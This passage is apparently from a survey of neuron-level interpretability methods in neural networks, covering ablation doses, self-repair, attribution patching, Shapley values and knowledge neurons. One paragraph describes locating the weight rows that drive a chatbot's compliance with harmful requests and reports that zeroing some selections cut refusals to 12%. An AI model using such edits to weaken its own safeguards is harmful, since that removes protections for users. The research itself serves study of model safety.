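Zeroing this neuron changes its activation four times as much as the swap does. If its activation on the *man* sentence had been −4.0, *m* would be 0 and zeroing would be a dose of 0. A researcher who zeroes one neuron on a thousand pairs of sentences therefore applies as many as a thousand different doses without choosing any of them. Mean ablation has the same problem. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, its doses were as large as 5.1 on pairs where the two activations were close.

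### A straight line through the doses

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a factual statement and answered whether it was true or false. They paired each statement with a counterpart, the same statement with a different fact in it, and kept only the pairs for which the model answered both correctly. The outcome was the average logit of the words for the correct answer (*true* or *false*) minus the average logit of the words for the incorrect one.

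One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They then used only the models' weights to choose other units whose output vectors make words such as *true*, *fake* and *wrong* more or less likely. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions taken from the weights of attention heads and MLP layers. The core could affect 81 of these units.

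For each of these units, they held the core at a chosen dose and measured how much the unit contributed to the verdict. They did this by giving the unit its value from the counterpart statement, with the core held at the matching dose there too, and recording how far the verdict fell. For most of the units, the contribution $E_r$ of unit *r* followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

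The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against the core. The table gives one counterweight from each model, with contributions summed over true and false statements.

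| Model | Core neurons | Core's share of the verdict | Counterweight in the normal run | With the core swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 53.9% | −2.14 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 54.9% | −5.74 | −1.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 56.6% | −1.52 | +0.07 |

In Gemma, the two values give a slope of about −1.6 and a contribution of about −0.5 at a dose of 0. So in the normal run, roughly −1.6 of this neuron's −2.14 is a response that opposes the core. When the core's signal disappears, so does this response, and an ablation study would record a gain of 1.6. At a dose of −1, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so the neuron, responding in the same way as before, pushes towards the right one.

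A backup that switches on would instead produce a curve that stays flat until the core's signal has dropped far enough, then rises. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

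They also compared the slopes with the models' weights. The more closely a unit's input weights matched the core's output vector, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the match predicted the unit's effect in the normal run just as well, so it isn't specific to the slope. It also doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It multiplies contributions by a positive number, so it can't by itself change a contribution's sign. The 4.5% figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and measured direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons and included effects through later layers.

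### Does a backup switch on?

The evidence covers one task and one position, the word right after the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues selected units with a readable connection to truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays, 52 to 16, may not be typical. The two extra doses fell between doses they had already tested, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line.

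Responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the claim of a linear response covers only doses between −1 and +1. Zero and mean ablation often fall outside that range, as they do for the invented neuron. The account therefore explains the direction of the compensation in these experiments better than its size.

Some counterweights are also very weak. Swapping Llama's core neuron lowers the verdict by 4.11, but the counterweight in the table changes by only 0.14. A unit can therefore follow the line closely and still offset very little of the drop.

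Ahmad and colleagues suggest that varying doses could explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Replacing the core's activation with one from a random statement changes little if that statement has the same answer, but amounts to a full swap if it has the opposite answer. This explanation is plausible for their task, but Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where no sentence has an obvious counterpart, so the dose is undefined in their experiments.

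On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights; the other three remain unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out true backups, which would hardly respond to the core in the normal run and become active only after an ablation.

### Finding backups after removing the main units

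In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues argue that backups do lie dormant. They prove that if a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant unit. To find it, a researcher first has to remove the units it backs up.

Their method starts with a set of main units, *S*, that the researcher already knows. She ablates each other unit *u* once in the intact model and once with *S* removed, then ranks the units by how much their effect has grown:

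$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

The size of an effect, $\mathcal{E}$, is the variance of the changes in the logits of all possible next words, weighted by each word's probability in the intact model. Changes to the logits of likely words therefore affect $\mathcal{E}$ most, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it. The researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer. A unit that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is.

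Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object circuit. They took the three name movers as the main units, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

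Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, so a score of 0.941 means that conditional co-ablation ranked the backup higher in about 1,001 of them. Some heads that weren't backups still ranked near the top of the list. Average precision, which is more sensitive to errors there, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the intact-model method.

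Most of the improvement came from comparing the model before and after *S* was removed. A method that used only the model with *S* removed reached 0.767, while a gradient-based approximation that compared both states reached 0.938, almost as good as the full method. Measuring the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name did even better, at 0.971, but it requires knowing the right name and closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups.

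The choice of main units also mattered. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing the 16 best matches gave an average score of only 0.40, so comparable damage alone wasn't enough to make the backups stand out. In a further test, they removed the name movers but held the outputs of the heads selected by their method at normal values. The model then did much worse, which is good evidence that those heads supply the compensation.

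These results don't settle whether backups switch on, because measurements in two states can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds linearly. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 − 0.4λ, which is 0.1 in the normal run (λ = 1) and 0.9 when the core is swapped (λ = −1). Someone who saw only those two numbers might call the head a dormant backup, although it is a counterweight that responds to λ at the same rate throughout. To tell which kind a given head is, researchers would have to test it at several values of λ in between.

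Conditional co-ablation also misses some compensation because it measures the size of an effect and ignores its sign. If Gemma's counterweight went from −2.14 to −0.5, it would compensate by about 1.6, but it would probably get a negative score because its effect would have shrunk. The same applies to the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. The method is therefore suited to finding units that become more important, and a researcher who wants to find all the compensation also has to look for units that oppose the output less.

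Gong and colleagues used the score to rank attention heads, but it works for any unit that adds to the residual stream. Testing every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small would take about 74,000 runs per prompt, far fewer than testing every pair would. However, the researcher must already know which main neurons to remove.

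## Searching a whole network for the neurons that matter

A model with 32 layers of 4,096 hidden units has 131,072 MLP neurons. Testing each one alone takes that many runs per prompt, and testing every pair takes about 8.6 billion. Testing each neuron separately at each word position takes even more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such tests for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

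Researchers therefore estimate all the effects with little compute, then run real interventions on the neurons with the largest estimates. The real interventions show which effects were overestimated. But researchers don't test neurons whose effects they wrongly estimated to be near zero, so the main danger of this shortcut is missing neurons that matter.

### Estimating every effect at once

The shortcut that takes the least compute is to run the model on two inputs and rank neurons by how much their activations differ. This ranking doesn't account for how later layers use the activations. In the invented loan network, neuron A changes from 1 to 0 when the applicant is a man instead of a woman, but it has no effect on the score.

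Attribution patching also takes the later layers into account, through the gradient. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the outcome *y* changes when its activation rises very slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the gradient for every neuron. If *a* is the neuron's activation in the current run and *a′* is the replacement, the estimated effect is

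$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Neuron A has a gradient of zero, so its estimate is correctly zero. The neuron that added 0.5 per unit of activation had an activation of 4.0 on the *nurse* sentence and 3.0 on the *man* sentence, so its estimate is (3.0 − 4.0) × 0.5 = −0.5, which is also correct. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for every neuron in the model.

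The estimate is inaccurate when the outcome isn't linear in *a*. Suppose the outcome is a logistic function of *a* − 4, and the swap lowers *a* from 10 to 0. The outcome falls from 0.998 to 0.018, so the true effect is −0.98. But the curve is saturated (almost flat) at 10, where the gradient is only 0.0025, so the estimate is −0.025, about 40 times too small. Starting from the other input gives 0.18 instead of 0.98, which is better but still poor because the curve is also fairly flat at 0.

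Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from *a* to *a′*:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\mathrm{IG}} = (a' - a) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt$$

In practice, researchers sample a few points along the line. Five points are enough here:

| Activation | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.045 | 0.098 |

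Multiplying the average by −10 gives −0.98, the right answer. For one neuron, the five gradient calculations take more computation than the single run that would measure the effect exactly. The method saves computation only when the researcher moves many neurons along their lines together, using the same passes for all of them. Each gradient then comes from a network in which the other neurons are changing too, so the result no longer estimates what happens when one neuron changes alone.

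Another option is to correct the first estimate for curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this by adding half the second derivative times the squared change in activation. In the saturated example, the correction adds −0.123 and brings the estimate to −0.15, still far from −0.98. The ratio of the correction to the original estimate is more useful here. Zhang and Wang treat a ratio near 1 as a warning that the error may be as large as the estimate, and in this example the ratio is about 5. For large changes, they split the swap into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

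They also found that most of the error comes from the part of the network after the patched unit. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. However, correcting the error raises the same computational problem as integrated gradients. A correction takes one forward and two backward passes, while a real intervention on one unit takes one forward pass, so the correction saves computation only if one calculation can serve many units.

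### AtP\* and the neurons that attribution patching misses

AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, addresses two ways the original method can miss important components. One is saturation in attention heads. A head sets its weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys, and when one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to a query or key barely affects the weights. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly after the swap and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This correction doesn't change the estimates for MLP neurons.

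Cancellation, the other kind of miss, does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the outcome by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.0 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1.0. If the gradient overestimates the second path by 25%, the estimate becomes 5.0 − 5.0 = 0, and the neuron drops to the bottom of the ranking. Near-cancellation is plausible because later layers often counteract earlier ones, as the work on compensation showed.

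AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the −5.0 leaves an estimate of 5.0, so the neuron no longer scores zero. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. It requires an extra backward pass per layer.

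Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by how many runs each needed to find the components with the largest true effects, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* usually found some of the components that attribution patching missed. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem even without AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and ordinary attribution patching for MLP neurons over many pairs.

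They also provide a way to check for important neurons that the search missed. The researcher patches random subsets of the neurons that the search set aside, then compares the subsets that contain a given neuron with those that don't. A neuron with a large effect would produce a clear difference. From these comparisons she can calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large the biggest missed effect could be.

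### Checking the shortcuts against real interventions

How well attribution patching works can depend heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimated effects of whole layers with their measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Kramár and colleagues had warned that the method might work less well on layers than on neurons, because a larger change leaves more room for non-linear effects.

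For MLP neurons, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They made 256 real measurements per layer, some on a representative sample of neurons and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction improves estimates of effect sizes more than rankings, since adding one number to all the unchecked estimates can't change their order from most positive to most negative.

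The most complete check comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which used a much smaller network called flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with wiring based on a map of real fly neurons. It has only 604 classes of connection, each linking one cell type to another, so Dhawan could intervene on every class and compare the measured effects with the estimates. He did this for two motion-detection behaviours in ten trained copies of the model, either removing a connection's signal or replacing it with its mean over other stimuli.

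| Method | Replacement it assumed | Replacement in the real test | Rank correlation, by behaviour | True top 20 in its own top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 10.0 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Mean | 0.19, 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Attribution patching | Mean | Mean | 0.88, 0.86 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.78, 0.61 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.12, 0.01 | 8.8 |
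| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.57, 0.39 | 10.1 |

An estimate therefore predicts effect sizes well only when the real test uses the replacement value that the estimate assumes. This match matters less for finding the strongest connections, but even the best method's top 20 included only 13 of the true top 20. Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler method, probably because Dhawan scaled all 604 connections together along the path, whereas the real test changed one at a time.

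Across the ten models and two behaviours, the true top 20s have 400 entries in total. Attribution patching left 72 of these out of its own top 40s, and integrated gradients left out 127. Dhawan detected no excess of inhibitory connections among these misses. Inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the receiving cell, made up half of the 72 and 44% of the 127, compared with 43% to 46% of the true top 20s.

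### Stable rankings can be wrong

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested seven ways of ranking neurons in five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used "neuron" to mean a row of any weight matrix in a layer, in attention blocks as well as MLPs. For each ranking, they zeroed the lowest-ranked rows, which should do little harm, and separately zeroed the highest-ranked rows, which should do a lot. They measured the harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

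The table shows five of the rankings for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the correlation between a ranking based on 8 texts and one based on 128.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weights times typical input (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
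| Average of the last two ranks | 0.945 | 66 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the units of earlier layers, layer by layer. It gave the least stable ranking but worked far better for pruning than the two most stable methods, which ranked essential rows as unimportant. Getting the same ranking from fresh data therefore shows only that the measurement is repeatable. The combined ranking wasn't safe to prune by either. Removing its lowest-ranked 30% left an average accuracy of 39% on eight standard tasks, compared with about 28%, the level of guessing, for the poor rankings.

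In a second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They ranked rows by how much more they promoted compliance on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, then zeroed the top rows to make the model refuse. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the gradient and relevance methods raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to over 80%. Zeroing the rows chosen by average activation lowered refusals to 12%, and zeroing random rows, with the same number in each layer as one of the successful selections, lowered them to 27%.

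Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both worked, but only 3% to 6% of the top rows chosen by either method were chosen by both. A search may therefore find one of many sets of rows that produce an effect, and a second search may find an almost entirely different set. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, but on the two larger models each method did better in half of the comparisons.

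Another shortcut is to rank neurons by how much information their activations carry. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, tested five language models on copying a domain name or an IP address from a short record. They first found important attention heads, then ranked the "neurons" in them, by which they meant single dimensions of a head's output. One ranking used the drop in the right answer's log-probability after zeroing the neuron. The other used information gain, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information.

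The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in one they were in different heads. Comparing only the top neurons is a strict test, because two nearly tied neurons can easily swap places. Still, the disagreement shows the same gap that Antverg and Belinkov had found with probes, between information a model contains and information it uses.

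### Choosing a set of neurons

Even a shortcut that perfectly estimated the effect of changing each neuron alone would be misleading wherever that effect is misleading. Top-*k*, the simplest way to choose a set of neurons, has the same weakness because it takes the *k* neurons with the largest individual effects.

Dhawan tested sets of the *k* highest-ranked connections by ablating every other connection and checking whether the model still judged motion correctly on at least six of eight clips. When he ranked connections by their true individual effects, the median set needed 320 of the 604 connections. Ranking by integrated gradients also required 320, and ranking by attribution patching required all 604. Measuring the effects exactly instead of estimating them therefore didn't produce a small set.

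Greedy search builds a set one neuron at a time, adding whichever helps most given those already chosen. Choosing 50 out of 131,072 neurons this way takes about 6.5 million runs per prompt, so researchers usually start from a shorter list. Greedy search can also miss neurons that have an effect only together, because adding either one alone doesn't help.

Dhawan searched flyvis for small sets of connections that preserved the tuning of the model's motion-sensitive cells. Greedily adding connections one at a time, up to 60 of them, failed in all ten models. He then added whole cell types, and so many connections at once, and removed the unnecessary connections. In six of the models, this produced working sets that greedy addition had missed, with only 13 to 31 connections beyond a common core.

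A greedy search can also remove units instead of adding them. Kadir and colleagues ablated up to ten heads cumulatively, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most further damage. This group shared only three to five heads with the 20 they had selected by testing heads one at a time, although the two sets were about equally important to the task. Like single ablations, this kind of search has trouble with redundant units. Kadir and colleagues also considered only the 30 heads with the largest single effects, which would exclude the fully dormant backups that conditional co-ablation is designed to find.

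### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used it to divide a network's performance among its neurons. Let *N* be the set of all *n* neurons, and let *V*(*S*) be the performance when only the neurons in *S* are intact and the rest are ablated. The value of neuron *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

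An equivalent procedure is easier to picture. Ablate every neuron, restore them one by one in a random order, and note how much the performance changes when neuron *i* comes back. The average over all possible orders is its Shapley value. Here are the results for the two on/off neurons:

| Order of restoring | Either is enough | Only both together work |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A gains 1, B gains 0 | A gains 0, B gains 1 |
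| B, then A | A gains 0, B gains 1 | A gains 1, B gains 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

In both circuits the Shapley values add up to 1, the whole output, while the effects of single removals did not in either. The Shapley value also works in the three-neuron case where every earlier measure failed, in which the output needs at least two of the three neurons. Restoring the second neuron raises the output from 0 to 1, so that neuron is credited with 1. Each neuron is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/3.

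*V* can be any measure of performance, including accuracy for one demographic group. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added neuron. *SHAPE* (2026), which applies Shapley values to pruning language models, notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for it is known.

Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values in three ways. They sample random orders instead of using them all. They skip sets with so many neurons missing that the network no longer works, since restoring one neuron there changes almost nothing. They also compute a confidence interval for each neuron and keep sampling only those whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In one image network, this third method reduced the samples needed from about 100,000 per neuron to under 10,000 for most neurons, and the ranking hardly changed.

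Ghorbani and Zou worked with image classifiers, whose units are filters. A filter applies the same weights at every location in an image and outputs a grid of numbers. To ablate a filter, they replaced its output with the mean of that output over a set of images. In Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. A ranking based on integrated gradients needed about twice as many filters to bring the accuracy down to chance.

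To test fairness, they trained a smaller network to classify the gender of faces. Its accuracy was 98.0% on photos like those in its training data, but only 54.7% on Black women in PPB, a photo set they describe as balanced across four groups. They used accuracy on PPB as *V* and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy rose to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average across PPB, but fell slightly on photos like the training data. Removing filters ranked by integrated gradients raised the PPB average to only 88.7%, and more filters had to be removed.

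These figures imply that accuracy fell for men, which the averages don't show. With four equal groups, a gain of 27.2 points for Black women raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire improvement. Ghorbani and Zou report that white women also gained substantially, so men's accuracy must have fallen by a similar amount. The edit may have worked partly by making the network more likely to classify any face as a woman's. The choice of *V* allows this because average accuracy rises whenever removing a filter helps more people than it hurts, whether or not the gap between groups narrows.

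The average over sets also doesn't show how removing a neuron affects the intact network. Both toy circuits give A a value of 0.5, but switching A off does nothing in one and eliminates the output in the other. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. If performance is 1 in the first two states and 0 otherwise, restoring either neuron loses 1 when it comes first and gains 1 when it comes second. Each neuron's Shapley value is therefore 0, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, even though removing either one from the intact network would reduce performance from 1 to 0. A researcher who plans to switch off particular neurons still has to measure the effect of removing just those neurons from the intact network.

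## What neuron interventions have shown outside fairness

After a search identifies neurons, researchers remove them or force them on to infer what they do. Outside fairness, the best-known experiments of this kind concern image recognition, factual recall, grammar and reasoning. Many found that changing very few neurons had large effects, but later tests changed what several of those effects seem to mean.

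### Do selective neurons matter more?

Some units in image networks respond strongly to one kind of picture and weakly to everything else. Much early work on understanding networks concentrated on these selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether they deserve the attention. They measured selectivity as

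$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds to dogs alone scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured the damage on test images. Setting units to their mean did even more damage, the reverse of what Li and Janson later found in GPT-2 small. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing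 others.

Morcos and colleagues also removed growing random sets of units. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Of 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units, and that selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

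These results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to distinguish 365 types of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

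Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it. But selectivity was a good guide to the damage to the worst-affected class, so both groups were right about the outcome they measured. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This result needs some caution because it relies on each unit's largest drop across 365 classes, which chance tends to inflate, and each class had only 200 test images. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the bed unit, because removing it reduced the number of correctly classified youth hostel images by 46 out of 200 and mainly hurt accuracy on scenes with beds.

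Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this objection and adds that redundancy between units can make the results of ablating single units misleading. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by penalising selectivity during training. Their networks didn't need selective units, and in some cases developing them made performance worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity helps a network learn during its first passes through the data, an effect that ablating a trained network can't reveal.

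### Removing and forcing units in image networks

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined ablation with labels for what each unit responds to. For each unit, they marked the regions of each image where its activation was in its top 1% and compared them with another network's map of the objects in the image. They labeled the unit with the concept that overlapped most with its regions.

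The overlaps were often small. The best airplane unit in their scene classifier scored 9.0%, where 100% would be an exact match between its regions and the airplanes. But a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different photo collection with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned to detect airplanes without airplane labels, presumably because airplanes help identify runways and hangars.

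For each type of scene, they removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by the damage. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Bau and colleagues then removed units in groups:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not? | Which of 365 scenes? |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | |
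| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. The top 20 units were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. The same was true of the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested the groups on new ones, so the results weren't simply due to units ranking highly by chance.

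But the 20 units don't form a separate ski-resort module. Each of the 365 scenes has 20 top units, and there are only 512 units, so a unit is in the top 20 for about 14 scenes on average. The experiment also doesn't directly show why the snow unit matters, because the unit's label comes from a correlation and the ablation shows only that the classifier uses the unit, not what it detects.

Bau and colleagues also studied an image generator, which turns random numbers into a picture. A unit in a generator may help draw a tree, but it can't be detecting one, because the picture doesn't exist yet when the unit becomes active. They set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero in a generator of church scenes. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% while buildings stayed the same. Where trees had disappeared, the generator drew the walls and windows behind them.

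Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees. Similarly, in a generator of kitchen images, a unit that matched parts of windows was inactive in some images with large windows.

The effect of forcing units on depended on where in the image it was done. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to a high value at one location at a time. On a building, especially over an existing window, this produced a door whose size and style suited the surroundings. On a tree or in the sky, it produced almost nothing, because later layers combine the activations with the rest of the scene. A researcher who had tested only the sky would have concluded that these units have nothing to do with doors.

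### Do a few neurons hold a fact?

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" to BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Their dataset has 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as *capital of*, with about nine wordings for each relation.

For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, moving its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold for most wordings of the fact, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrasing.

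This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of BERT's 36,864 neurons. That number is partly a product of the procedure, because Dai and colleagues started the required share of wordings at 70% and adjusted it until each relation averaged two to five neurons. It therefore doesn't show that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero in BERT lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same interventions on neurons chosen for high activation changed it by only −1.47% and −1.27%. The 29% drop is relative to the original probability, so if BERT gave *Dublin* a probability of 60%, an average drop would leave it at about 43%, and *Dublin* would probably still be the top answer.

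Some of these neurons seem to represent the relation more than the particular fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. A neuron that helps the model predict *Dublin* may therefore also help it predict other capitals.

Dai and colleagues then edited facts in BERT by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons in the same way.

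This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any neuron that is active at the blank writes its output vector into the residual stream, and a vector that contains eight copies of a word's encoding will promote that word. Random neurons are probably a poor comparison because most are barely active there. A fairer control would edit neurons that are just as active as the knowledge neurons but have low attribution scores.

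They also tried to erase whole relations that can reveal personal information, by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts. The table shows the effect on perplexity:

| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Place of work | 58.0 | 140.0 | 10.1% |
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
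| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |

The erasure did little damage to other relations. However, a perplexity of 1,450 is equivalent to choosing among 1,450 equally likely words, so BERT predicted birthplaces very poorly even before the erasure. The erasure had the least effect on citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best.

### What an edit to a fact changes

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron in layer 10 shared by *this* and *that*, and another in layer 9 shared by *these* and *those*. Suppressing either neuron shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words.

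So a method that seemed to locate stored facts locates a rule of grammar just as easily. This removes one reason for calling the original neurons a store of knowledge, because the same evidence would turn up for almost anything that makes one word more likely than another. Those neurons may still help recall facts, since an MLP could well handle both facts and grammar.

Niu and colleagues also found that editing the neurons' activations shifts the probabilities of answers but has only a limited effect on which answer is most probable. They add that the patterns the search picks out partly follow superficial cues, such as how often two words occur together.

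Niu and colleagues next tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that should change with it. If someone edits a model to make Rome the capital of Canada, it should also name Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. Likewise, a model edited to say that a dentist treats toothaches should also say that a dentist treats tooth pain. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, failed both the symmetry and synonym tests. An earlier evaluation, which Niu and colleagues cite, tested whether edits carry over to their consequences. For example, after an edit that moves a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of simple rewordings but only about 50% of such consequences.

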